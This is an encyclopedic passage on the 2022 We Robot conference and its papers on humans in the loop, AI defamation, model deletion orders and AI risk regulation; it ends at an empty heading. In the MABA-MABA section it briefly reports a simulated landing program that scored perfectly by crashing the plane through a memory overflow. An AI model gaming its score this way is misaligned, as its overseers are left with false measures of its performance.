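# We Robot 2022, the robotics law and policy conference at the University of Washington

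## How the conference worked and who took part

We Robot is a yearly conference on the law and policy of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Lawyers, engineers and social scientists meet to discuss draft papers they have read beforehand. The eleventh edition took place at the University of Washington School of Law in Seattle from 14 to 16 September 2022, hosted by the university's Tech Policy Lab. The twelve papers known from its program deal with who should be responsible for harm caused by an automated system, how law can address risks before an accident happens, and how robots affect the people who live and work near them. At least two of the drafts became law review articles the following year, and these may contain claims that were not in the versions discussed in Seattle.

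### From Miami to Berlin

Law professors Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa founded We Robot. They wanted lawyers and engineers to think early about the conflicts robots would bring, according to net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026) by Wendy Grossman, a journalist who has reported on almost every edition. The University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* page lists Froomkin as sole founder and gives the year as 2012. We Robot's *Madeleine Clare Elish Will Lead Discussion on the Political Implications of Autonomous Vehicles*, a page of announcements from 2021, includes a biography of Calo that lists all three founders and gives the year as 2011. The first meeting took place in Miami in 2012, so the earlier date probably refers to the planning.

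After that, Stanford, Yale and the University of Washington each hosted the conference, with Miami hosting in between. Because of Covid, Ottawa ran the 2020 edition online and in September instead of April. The 2022 conference was the second in Seattle, seven years after the first. Boston University hosted in 2023, followed by the University of Windsor in Ontario in 2025 and Berlin in April 2026.

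Accounts differ on whether the conference met in 2024. The Miami list has an entry for that year, "We Robot Europe", but Grossman writes that the organisers skipped a year to get back to their April dates. The numbering is consistent with Grossman's account. Eleven editions had taken place by the end of 2022, and Boston, Windsor and Berlin make fourteen. The organisers of the Berlin meeting called it the 14th annual conference, so they did not count a meeting in 2024. They also described the conference as "now expanding to Europe", which would be odd if it had already met there two years earlier. The Miami entry is probably a mistake or refers to an event outside the numbered series.

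Calo looked back on the conference's first decade in an interview for GeekWire's *Robot law*, a podcast preview of the 2022 meeting. By then American states had passed laws on drones, driverless cars and delivery robots, and there were federal rules as well. He claimed more broadly that problems discussed at We Robot tended to arise in practice within a few years. As an organiser he has an interest in believing this, but one of the examples supports it well. In 2016 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish presented a paper there on "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and liability in the handoff from human to machine became a practical legal question.

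### How papers, posters and robots got in

Anyone who wanted to present a paper at We Robot 2022 first had to submit an anonymous abstract of 500 to 1,000 words. The organisers warned in their call for papers that they would reject longer abstracts unread. Applicants could add up to five references to show where the work stood in the existing literature. They also had to supply a separate sheet listing each contributor's job title, without names or institutions. The organisers asked for this because reviewers of fully blind proposals had sometimes been unable to tell whether one person or a team was behind an ambitious plan, or whether the applicants had the training to carry it out.

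The call for papers gives the abstract deadline as 7 March in one place and 11 March in another. Decisions were due on 9 May and full papers on 8 August, five weeks before the conference. Authors who met the August deadline paid no conference fee, which makes sense because the audience had to read everything in advance. The organisers also hoped to cover travel and lodging for one presenter per paper.

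The year before the 2022 conference, We Robot (2021) reported that it had accepted less than 15% of submissions through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names.

Calo chaired the ten-member program committee. The other members were Howard Chizeck, Kate Darling, Michael Froomkin, Meg Leta Jones, Jason Millar, Robin Murphy, Laurel Riek, Bill Smart and Kristen Thomasen, a mix of legal scholars, roboticists and people who work between the two fields. Darling, Riek and Thomasen also had papers on the program. This is hard to avoid in a small field, and the anonymous abstracts offered some protection against favouritism. The call contains no separate procedure for proposals by committee members.

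People without a finished paper could propose a poster or a demonstration instead. Posters were for early or late-breaking work. Each required a description of up to 500 words, a one-minute talk in a "lightning round", and an author to stand by the poster and answer questions. In demonstrations, robot builders presented their own machines, and these presentations could be purely descriptive. The committee preferred hardware and asked people to bring their robot if they could.

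The University of Washington School of Law's *Coming This Fall* (2022) lists admission at $25, with or without the workshop day, and $70 with dinner. People could also attend online.

### What a discussant does

At We Robot, a discussant presents the paper, rather than the author as at an ordinary academic conference. The organisers assign the discussant to lead the discussion of another scholar's work. They set out the routine in 2014. For each paper that had its own session, they chose an expert from a university or from practice, who summarised the argument and then discussed its strengths and weaknesses. The authors replied, and after about fifteen minutes in all, the audience joined in.

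The founders partly modeled We Robot on the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, a yearly workshop on draft papers about privacy law, as Grossman noted in net.wars in 2023. Before the 2021 meeting, the organizers told attendees that they expected everyone to read the papers for both main days in advance, because most authors would not present them. There are signs that this practice continued in 2022. A copy of that year's program refers registered guests to an email of 6 September for the password to one of the papers.

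An author who gives a talk decides what to stress and what to pass over, and often uses most of the time. When a discussant summarizes the paper instead, the author learns how a careful reader understood it, which may differ from what the author meant. The author also hears objections while the paper can still be changed. However, the discussant's reading frames the debate, and anyone who hasn't read the paper has only that reading to go on.

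The organisers often chose discussants from outside the author's field. In 2021 Deb Raji, a computer scientist who audits algorithms for bias, led the session on a paper against legal rights for robots. Elish, the anthropologist, led one on fleets of driverless cars as public infrastructure.

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, is the one discussant known with certainty for 2022. He led the session on *Humans in the Loop*, a paper about people who take part in decisions that an algorithm also helps to make. His CV (Selbst, *Andrew Selbst CV*) lists him as "Discussant", with the three authors, the conference and the month. The eyewitness report by Grossman (2022), *Insert a human*, also includes a remark that Selbst made "in discussing this paper". Selbst suited the format because he had designed integrated circuits before going into law. He had also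 taken part as an author in 2021, when Calo was the discussant for his draft on the legal construction of "black boxes".

It is unclear whether the session changed the paper. Selbst said in Seattle that the loop matters, rather than the human in it, and *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) ends with similar advice, to regulate the whole system of human and machine. *Humans in the Loop* thanks both Selbst and the conference, along with ten other workshops and meetings and more than thirty colleagues. The acknowledgment does not list who suggested what, and the three may well have held this view already.

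The discussants of the other eleven papers are not named in the law school's speaker list, the available copy of the program, the session video descriptions or Grossman's reports.

### The program

The Tech Policy Lab held a workshop day on Wednesday, 14 September, at the Pacific Science Center, a science museum in Seattle. There were no advance papers. Bill Smart, a roboticist at Oregon State University, opened by asking why robotics is hard. Participants then tried to design delivery robots and write house rules for a robot servant (Grossman, 2022, *Coding ethics*).

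The paper sessions were on Thursday and Friday. The papers' titles survive in a copy of the program on Skolerobot, a Norwegian blog, but the copy doesn't give days or times. It is a weak source alone, but all twenty authors it lists also appear on the law school's list of speakers, and other accounts confirm many of the papers. These accounts include a report in The Columbian (2022), a Washington State newspaper, and Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the published version of another draft, which includes a note thanking We Robot.

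| Paper | Authors | Subject | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humans in the Loop* | Margot Kaminski (Colorado), Nicholson Price (Michigan), Rebecca Crootof (Richmond) | People inside algorithmic decisions | Grossman; Selbst; Crootof and colleagues |
| *Prediction as Defamation* | Hideyuki Matsumi (Vrije Universiteit Brussel) | Whether an AI prediction is a statement of fact or an opinion | – |
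| *Regulating the Risks of AI* | Margot Kaminski (Colorado) | Law that tries to reduce harms in advance | *Regulating the Risks of AI* |
| *Safety Paradoxes* | Kristen Thomasen (British Columbia) | "Safety" as an aim of robot and AI legislation | – |
| *Algorithmic Rulemaking vs. Algorithmic Guidance* | Peter Henderson and Mark Krass (Stanford) | Rules and guidance in relation to algorithms | – |
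| *Tales from the Sausage Factory* | Daniel Hinkle (American Association for Justice) | Three cases of state legislation on robots | – |
| *If It Ain't Broke, Don't Fix It* | Bhargavi Ganesh, Stuart Anderson and Shannon Vallor (Edinburgh) | Steamboat accidents and AI governance | Grossman |
| *Understanding AI Ethics as Cultural Practice* | Mona Sloane (Tübingen and New York University) | AI ethics as a cultural activity | – |
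| *LuLaRobot* | Daniella DiPaola and Kate Darling (MIT) | Robots that market products through social ties | Grossman |
| *K9 Police Robots* | Carolin Kemper and Michael Kolain (German Research Institute for Public Administration) | Four-legged robots in police work | Grossman; The Columbian |
| *America's Next "Stop Model!"* | Jevan Hutson (Hintze Law) and Ben Winters (Electronic Privacy Information Center) | Orders to delete algorithms built on unlawfully obtained data | GeekWire, on the topic |
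| *Designing for Exit* | Elin Björling (Washington) and Laurel Riek (UC San Diego) | What happens when a robot leaves | Grossman; The Columbian |

The sources only partly show which papers were discussed on which day. According to Grossman, *Humans in the Loop* was discussed first, which puts it on Thursday, 15 September. The titles on the blog fall into two groups, which may be Thursday's and Friday's papers. The first group runs from *Humans in the Loop* to the steamboat paper, and the second begins with Sloane. *Designing for Exit* appears at the end of both. The Tech Policy Lab's video library has recordings of Thursday afternoon and of Friday morning and afternoon, without speakers' names. It has no recording of Thursday morning, the most likely time for Selbst's session. The University of Washington School of Law says its digital archive has recordings from 2015 and 2022, but it lists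 only sessions from 2015.

The law school's list also has fifteen speakers who are not in the blog's copy at all. They form four groups:

- Fumio Shimpo and Kimie Hatakeyama of Keio University in Japan, with Janina Zakrzewski of Tübingen and Takayuki Kato of Toyo University
- Tugba Basaran Akmazoglu and Jennifer Chandler of the University of Ottawa
- Jesse Parent, Bradly Alicea, Avery Lim and Erin Higgs of the Orthogonal Research and Education Lab, with Jenny Liu Zhang of Plot Twisters
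- Andrew Hundt of Johns Hopkins, with William Agnew, Severin Kacianka and Matthew Gombolay

The list gives no titles with these names. Matsumi appears twice, once alone and once in the middle of the Keio group. This suggests that the law school joined the author lines of separate contributions, and that one of these was a joint contribution by the Keio group. Some of the four may have brought posters.

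Legal scholars wrote most of the papers, but authors also came from a trial lawyers' association, a privacy organisation and a law firm. Five of the twelve papers had an author at an institution outside the United States.

### The audience and the machines

The Columbian reported that 170 people from various parts of the world attended, but did not specify whether that figure included people who watched online. Attendees could inspect three robots in the law school's foyer.

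Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, drew the biggest crowd. It had an added arm that could open doors and drag objects, and its base price was around $100,000. The university's Robot Learning Lab was using it for search and rescue research. Rosario Scalise, a doctoral student there, told the newspaper that robots could manage hiking trails at the second or third of five difficulty grades. Loose rock was difficult because a robot struggles to estimate friction or a stone's weight at the moment its foot comes down, while people and animals anticipate a slip or recover from it quickly.

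Stretch, a robot from the Californian company Hello Robot, has a telescopic arm that slides up and down a four-foot pole on a wheeled base. It cost $17,950. In Seattle, it picked up a cup. Henry Evans, whom a stroke had left mute and paralysed in all four limbs, had used a Stretch to scratch an itch, brush his hair and feed himself.

The third robot, Amazon's Astro, got lost in the law school's foyer. Astro is a home monitor on wheels, barely a foot and a half high, that follows its owner and watches for strangers. It first has to map its surroundings. Smart, who had brought the robot and also worked with Amazon as a visiting scholar, said that mapping a house would take twenty minutes at most. But Astro measures distance by bouncing light off walls, and while most walls in a house are solid, the foyer has huge glass ones. Smart explained that "the light beam goes right through the glass".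 Astro wandered around, unable to measure the room.

### Sociotechnical systems

Grossman kept hearing the phrase "sociotechnical systems", which means a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work. One example that Crootof and colleagues give at the start of their article is a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis. The algorithm calculates a risk, a nurse notices the alert or misses it among thirty others, and hospital policy determines who must respond and how fast. If a patient dies because nobody came, the system has failed, even though the software worked as intended. An experienced nurse can also make up for a poor algorithm.

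Testing the algorithm and training the nurse separately will not show how the two behave together, so lawmakers need to regulate the combined system. Crootof and colleagues stress that human-machine systems are more than the sum of their parts. They look to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices for examples of better regulation, and group the lessons into technological design, human dynamics and organisational dynamics.

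Researchers had been moving towards this view for some time. Selbst, danah boyd and others published *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* in 2019. "Abstraction" here means leaving out detail to make a problem manageable, as when a computer scientist treats bias as a property of a dataset and ignores the office where a clerk will use the resulting score. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies a similar criticism to research on AI safety, fairness in machine learning, and autonomous systems with humans in the loop. Each field handles the social and the technical at its own level of abstraction, which leaves it with blind spots.

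Grossman welcomed the phrase as the end of a long shift at We Robot. In 2012 people were excited about robots as machines that move on their own. By 2018 the mood had turned gloomy, with much talk of AI that made life worse for vulnerable people, and by 2022 the subject was partnerships of humans and machines. This is one observer's impression, and none of the twelve titles contains the word "sociotechnical". The word had already appeared at the conference in 2021, when Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon showed a poster on finding "sociotechnical failures" in AI systems, and the organisers of a robot ethics competition used it to describe the problem of a robot whose teenage owner asks it to fetch alcohol.

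In practice, it is difficult to decide where to stop counting people as in the loop. Selbst included people whose control is invisible, such as a worker who adjusts the data in a benefits system so that a particularly vulnerable child gets help. An official description of that system might not mention the worker, and a regulator who relied on it would misjudge how decisions are made and who makes them.

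## Who is responsible when an automated system does harm

To hold someone responsible for an automated decision, a court or regulator has to know who took part in it. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. A doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic program fits this definition, and so does a military commander who rejects a target that a program recommended. If software turns down job applicants and nobody can step in, there is no human in the loop. The definition doesn't require the human to be effective, so someone who approves every result without reading it still counts.

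Crootof and colleagues use this definition because most lawmakers think in these terms, but they also call it misleading because it leaves out the people who choose the training data, set the level of confidence at which a program acts, and decide to buy it. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how one describes the task. An elevator has had no human in the loop since the operators left if its task is to move between floors, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. This matters for the European Union's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions made "solely" by automated means. The restriction applies to the final step, so it may miss a score that largely determines what an employee then decides.

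They argue for regulating the whole system because law already influences whether a human is in the loop, humans and algorithms fail in different ways, and combining them adds new failures. The full argument comes from the 2023 article, but Grossman's *Insert a human* confirms that the draft discussed in Seattle already contained its central warning, the "MABA-MABA trap".

### How law puts people in the loop or keeps them out

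Some laws require human involvement in automated systems. In a survey that Crootof and colleagues use, Ben Green found more than forty policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Colorado, for instance, requires "meaningful human review" when a state agency uses facial recognition for decisions with legal effects, and the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the result. Other laws may require human involvement unintentionally. Two road traffic treaties, from 1949 and 1968, require every vehicle to have a driver, which could be read as a ban on driverless cars.

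The law can also give organizations a reason to keep a human involved in automated decisions. In the United States, software that advises a health professional usually avoids the approval process for medical devices if the professional can review the basis for the advice. The Duke University team behind a sepsis warning system worked with regulators to make sure it qualified for this exemption. Teachers in Houston successfully challenged an algorithm that rated their work because they could not find out how it reached its conclusions. Such challenges are harder to win when an official has signed off on the decision, which gives government agencies a different reason to involve a human.

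In other fields, the pressure is to leave humans out of decisions. Trading algorithms act in millionths of a second, so any firm that adds a human will lose money unless the law requires one. Liability could have a similar effect in medicine. Froomkin and Kerr, two of We Robot's founders, and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argued that once an algorithm outperforms doctors, following it may become the legal standard of care. Doctors who wrongly overruled it would then be liable, so most would defer to it.

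Crootof and colleagues found no law that prohibits a human in the loop, only a proposal for such a law. The nearest precedent they give is mandatory sentencing, which limited judges' discretion in order to make punishments more uniform.

### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what humans and machines each do well in air traffic control. Engineers later called such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Humans can handle unfamiliar situations and give reasons for what they do, but they are inconsistent and get tired. One study found that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. Algorithms are fast and consistent but can go wrong in strange ways. A program that was supposed to land a simulated plane with minimum force got a perfect score by crashing it, because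 the enormous force overflowed the computer's memory and registered as a tiny one.

General-purpose AI models have become much more flexible since 2023, so parts of the machine column are out of date, but the argument does not depend on those details. The trap is to expect that adding a human to an automated decision will combine the strengths of both, when it may combine their weaknesses and create new ones. People trust the machine too much, or lose the skills they would need to replace it. They may also receive control too late to use it. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before a crash.

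The collision of the destroyer USS John McCain in 2017 shows how such failures combine. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed sailors at different stations to transfer the steering without noticing. The display showed which station was in control, but in type so small that neither helmsman saw it. The crew believed they had lost steering, and the ship hit another vessel. Ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

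Accidents like this show that a hybrid system can have its own kinds of failure, but they don't show how often a human makes matters worse. Another of the article's examples suggests that a human can help. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, and an audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewed cases may have been different to begin with. The reviewers probably prevented some false accusations, but they also let many through.

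### Nine reasons to have a human there

Lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely explain what they want that person to do. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person may fill several of them. In their example, a regulator wants a human in the loop when police use facial recognition. They discuss the corrective, resilience, dignitary, accountability and friction roles for this example. The other entries in the right-hand column are extrapolations.

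| Role | Purpose | Example in police facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt a result to unusual circumstances | Reject a false match before it leads to an arrest |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Halt searches when the software malfunctions |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explain to a suspect why police acted on a match |
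| Dignitary | Avoid treating people as mere objects | Have a person decide who becomes a suspect |
| Accountability | Take legal or moral responsibility | Answer for a wrongful arrest |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | Let officials point to a reviewer, effective or not |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Limit how many searches police can run |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keep trained face examiners employed |
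| Interface | Help others to use the system | Run searches for detectives and explain the results |

A human reviewer who is there to catch errors must be able to change the result. One who only explains decisions needs to understand them but not to change them, and one who is there to take the blame needs neither ability. So when a union demands a human "to catch mistakes," it is useful to know whether the demand is really about jobs, because a better algorithm might catch more mistakes.

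Suppose the regulator wants to prevent false arrests, particularly of women and people of colour, for whom the software makes more errors. The human reviewer's role is then corrective. The regulator would next consider existing law, such as constitutional limits on searches and the right to due process, and then the practical conditions. Police should buy only software that meets a minimum standard of accuracy and has been tested with human reviewers. The reviewers need training, enough job security to disagree with their superiors, and regular audits to show them how the system performs.

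None of this would help people who object to the power that even accurate facial recognition gives the police. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge this and take no position on whether a human in the loop is the right answer to facial recognition.

### Moral crumple zones and the Uber crash

Elish took the term "moral crumple zone" from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human who takes the blame protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. Holding that human responsible can be fair, but Crootof and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether the person had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

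The Uber crash of March 2018 is a difficult case by this standard. A test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

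In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so the driver had some control. But the job was to watch a machine that rarely needed help, and people are known to be bad at that. Uber had designed the job and removed a backup, yet only the driver was convicted of a crime. In her report from Seattle, Grossman also gave the safety driver as an example of a moral crumple zone, along with badly paid workers who use a scoring system to award welfare benefits.

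### Regulating the whole system

These cases fit well with Selbst's comment that the loop matters more than the human. The three fields that Crootof and colleagues take as models are examples of how rules can cover a whole loop.

American railway rules are the most detailed. Designers of automatic train control must give operators adequate warning before they have to act, and keep them involved so that they do not lose track of the situation. Displays may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience.

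The rules for nuclear reactors changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Staff there uncovered the reactor core by mistake, partly because an instrument showed an open valve as closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the core. Certain applicants for a construction permit must now show that their control room follows current research on how people work with machines, and 563 pages of guidelines cover the details.

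The guidance for medical devices is more general because many kinds of people may use a device in a noisy ward or a moving ambulance. Manufacturers of certain devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively.

All three fields have expert agencies and harms that are easy to recognise, such as a derailment or a meltdown. It is much harder to test whether a reviewer has protected someone's dignity. Crootof and colleagues admit that regulation this heavy will not always be worthwhile, and that an audit or a right to contest a decision may sometimes work better.

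They use the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act as a warning. The draft required companies building high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight, but the organisations using the systems only had to follow the instructions. Those organisations had no duty to train the overseer, give that person any authority or prevent fatigue, so nobody was responsible for the combined system of human and machine. The overseer was also supposed to "fully understand" the system, which could make it easier to blame that person when it failed.

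The final Act of 2024 partly answers this criticism. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In Article 14, on human oversight, "fully understand" became "properly understand". But builders and users still have separate duties, and the oversight rules contain nothing as specific as the railway rules on displays. These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometric identification, so they would not yet apply to those uses in late 2026.

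### Is a prediction a statement of fact?

Rules on oversight try to prevent harm, whereas defamation law gives people a claim after a false statement has damaged their reputation. Matsumi's paper was about whether predictive AI asserts a fact or expresses an opinion, according to its full title in Skolerobot's copy of the program. In American law that distinction can decide a defamation case, because the claimant has to show a false assertion of fact. The test is how a reasonable reader would understand the words. AEI, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over an obscene parody in Hustler magazine because no reasonable reader would have believed it. But an opinion can still be defamatory if it implies a false fact, as the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990).

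Suppose a screening company tells a landlord that an applicant has an 80% chance of missing a rent payment within a year. Nobody can prove the forecast false when it is made, and even a tenant who always pays wouldn't disprove it, because it left a 20% chance of that. A court might well call it an opinion. But the landlord will also assume that the company checked the right person's records. If it used the eviction history of someone with the same name, the score implies something false about the applicant's past, and the applicant's legal claim becomes much stronger. The Michigan system is a simpler case because it accused people of having already committed fraud.

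In a later article, *The Prediction Society*, Matsumi and the privacy scholar Daniel Solove distinguish predictions about the future from inferences about the past or present. They argue that predictions lie somewhere between truth and falsehood, so a legal right to correct inaccurate data does little to help people challenge them. The article is about privacy and data protection law. A court could accept its view of predictions and still find that a particular score implied a false fact.

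The leading American ruling on AI and defamation came in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that Riehl did not believe the answer at first and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. The court also found no evidence of negligence. As a public figure in this context, Walters would have had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. According to AEI, the judge held that this required evidence about the particular output, not just a general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

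This standard is hard to meet when a program writes the words and no employee sees them before the user does. AEI welcomed the ruling because it gives journalists a reason not to rely on chatbots. That does little to help the person the chatbot made false statements about, who could not control whether anyone relied on it.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) noted in February that early results favoured AI developers, but on narrow grounds, and that harder cases were pending. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) still listed reasonable reliance and the effect of disclaimers among the questions the case raised. Both questions matter for predictions such as tenant scores, because landlords pay for these scores in order to rely on them, whereas Riehl doubted what he read.

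### Orders to delete algorithms

Someone who wins a defamation case may receive money, but the model can stay in use. Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, argued for algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete models or algorithms built on unlawfully obtained data. The name comes from orders that make a company give up illegal profits. The paper was a very early draft with some sections still in note form, and it is more useful on existing cases than on what other agencies might do.

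The remedy grew out of the work of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Hutson and Winters discussed three orders:

- **Cambridge Analytica (2019):** The political consultancy had deceived people about its collection of Facebook data. It had to delete the data and any algorithms or equations that came from it, even in part.
- **Everalbum (2021):** The company ran a photo app and had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. It had 90 days to delete the resulting models.
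- **Kurbo (2022):** This weight-loss app for children, from the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, had collected personal information without proper parental consent. The company had to destroy models built with it, confirm this under oath and keep records for ten years.

The FTC can include deletion in a settlement, as it did with Everalbum and Kurbo. Hutson and Winters argued that it can probably also ask a court for deletion when a company violates an earlier FTC order. They believed the Supreme Court had closed a more direct route to court with *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in 2021. But that decision concerned only monetary remedies, and they noted elsewhere in the draft that deletion is not one, so this route may still be open. They wanted legislators to write the remedy into law.

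Deletion takes away what a company gained from the data, which a fine may not do. Hutson and Winters warned that an outdated privacy policy might be enough to contaminate a company's main model, and that some companies would not survive losing it. However, deletion does not compensate the people whose data the company took or reverse decisions already made with the model.

Deletion is also hard to carry out. A company may not know which data went into which model, especially if it bought a finished model and adapted it. The FTC has to rely heavily on sworn statements from a company that has already broken the law. Hutson and Winters suggested requiring companies to record where their data comes from and having independent, publicly funded bodies check the deletion.

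The FTC has since extended the deletion remedy beyond cases of unlawfully collected data. In December 2023 it settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), this was the first time the agency used its power over unfair practices against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI. Rite Aid employees had followed and confronted customers because of false matches, so having humans in the loop did not prevent the harm. Deletion alone would have left the company free to buy another system and use it the same way, so the settlement also banned it for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

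Christina Lee, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that deleting a model is often the wrong remedy. She separates cases where a company did wrong in creating the model from those where the harm comes from its use. Frazier and Lee (2026) were still discussing the issue in an August interview.

Another objection is that deletion can be disproportionate. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) argued that it would probably be excessive and contrary to law in cases such as The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, where it could destroy a whole model over one publisher's share of the training data. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) accepts that the threat of deletion can deter companies and help manage continuing harm, but still finds the remedy seriously flawed. Private plaintiffs also increasingly ask for deletion,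 so judges will have to decide how much unlawful data justifies the loss of a model.

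## What it means to regulate AI for risk and safety

Risk regulation is law meant to assess and reduce possible harms in advance, whereas deletion orders and defamation suits come after someone has done harm. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* examines what lawmakers commit to when they choose risk regulation for AI. It compares five attempts: the European Union's data protection law, the 2021 draft of its AI Act, a US federal bill called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a Washington State bill on government use of algorithms, and voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency.

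Much of this comparison was probably in the draft discussed in Seattle. Bayes and Jenkins (2022), who attended for the robot company Everyday Robots, reported that presenters compared American and European approaches to AI regulation and explored different models of governance. They did not name an author, but Kaminski's paper fits the description better than any other title on the program. NIST finished its guidance in January 2023, so Kaminski must have added the remarks on the final version after the conference.

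### Why lawmakers did not rely on liability

A person who sues over an accident usually has to show that the defendant caused it and could have foreseen it. Both are hard to prove with AI. Several companies may have contributed to a system, its programmers may be unable to explain a particular result, and some developers want their systems to produce unexpected results. Expert witnesses make a lawsuit expensive, and many harms are too small or uncertain for one person to sue over, although they add up across a population.

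A regulator can act before anyone gets hurt and can change a system's design for everyone it will affect. Kaminski illustrates this with the Uber crash. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The lone operators got bored on long shifts and looked at their phones more often. Five days before the crash, a manager urged executives to bring back the second person. Volvo, which made the car, tested the emergency braking that Uber had switched off and found it would have prevented the collision 17 times out of 20.

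The prosecution of the driver dealt with one death. Treating the crash as a risk means asking about crews, shifts and brakes, and Kaminski considers this description more accurate in many ways. But it also means taking for granted that companies will put self-driving cars on the road and that these cars will kill some people.

Regulators have three kinds of tools for dealing with risk. They can ban or license a technology before anyone uses it, require developers to assess and reduce its risks, or monitor and recall it after release. For AI, lawmakers have relied mostly on the second kind, mainly through impact assessments, in which a company or public agency identifies what could go wrong with a system and plans how to reduce the danger. Companies often assess themselves, which is one reason Kaminski calls this risk regulation "lite".

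### The policy baggage

Kaminski uses "policy baggage" for the known tools and problems that come with a borrowed type of regulation. One problem is that risk regulation usually assumes people will use the technology. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls this attitude "techno-correctionist", because it leads people to repair a system without asking whether to use it at all.

*Regulating the Risks of AI* gives two medical examples of when this matters. In 2019, researchers studied a program that selected patients for extra care based on the cost of their past treatment. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the program cut the number of Black patients selected by more than half. The researchers recommended a better measure of need, which seems sensible.

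NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of opioid abuse, is a harder case. Cancer patients who see several specialists can look like people shopping for drugs, and the score also draws on criminal justice records. Doctors formally make the final decision, but most states require them to consult such databases or risk their licences. Few people seriously propose abolishing the databases, although Kaminski cites research that found no scientific evidence that they reduce overdose deaths. If the databases do not work, making the score less biased would not help much.

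Risk regulation also handles unquantifiable harms badly. Formal analysis defines risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss, but a loss of dignity or privacy often can't be expressed as a number. The draft AI Act required developers to test high-risk systems against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This makes sense for testing a car's brakes, but little sense for assessing harm to a person's autonomy.

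Risk calculations can leave out even physical disasters. Complex systems tend to have many tiny failures and a few enormous ones, and nobody can predict what the enormous ones will be. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission once left terrorist attacks out of its analysis because it could not quantify them.

Technical language can also hide policy choices. Wendy Wagner, a scholar of environmental law, calls this the "science charade". When regulators had to estimate from animal studies how much of a substance people could safely eat, they settled on a safety factor of 100. The number was a judgement about how careful to be, though it looked like a scientific finding. "Fairness" in AI poses the same problem. Some people think it means treating everyone alike, while others think it requires attention to existing disadvantage. The draft AI Act left much of the detail to private standards bodies,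 so engineers could settle this political dispute without most voters hearing about it.

Finally, risk regulation rarely compensates the injured. It can even take away their existing claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred lawsuits under state law. None of Kaminski's five examples would give companies such immunity, but many claims over privacy or discrimination would still face the obstacles that made lawmakers doubt liability. Regulators also learn from lawsuits what is going wrong, and without lawsuits they depend more on information from the companies they supervise.

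Some of this baggage is unavoidable, because lawmakers cannot make dignity measurable, but they can address other parts of it, for example by adding a right to sue. Kaminski wants to keep risk regulation and add to it, and repeats this in *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short Lawfare summary of the article. The additions could include licences that allow only certain uses, mandatory off switches, and a right for individuals to contest decisions.

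### Four models under one name

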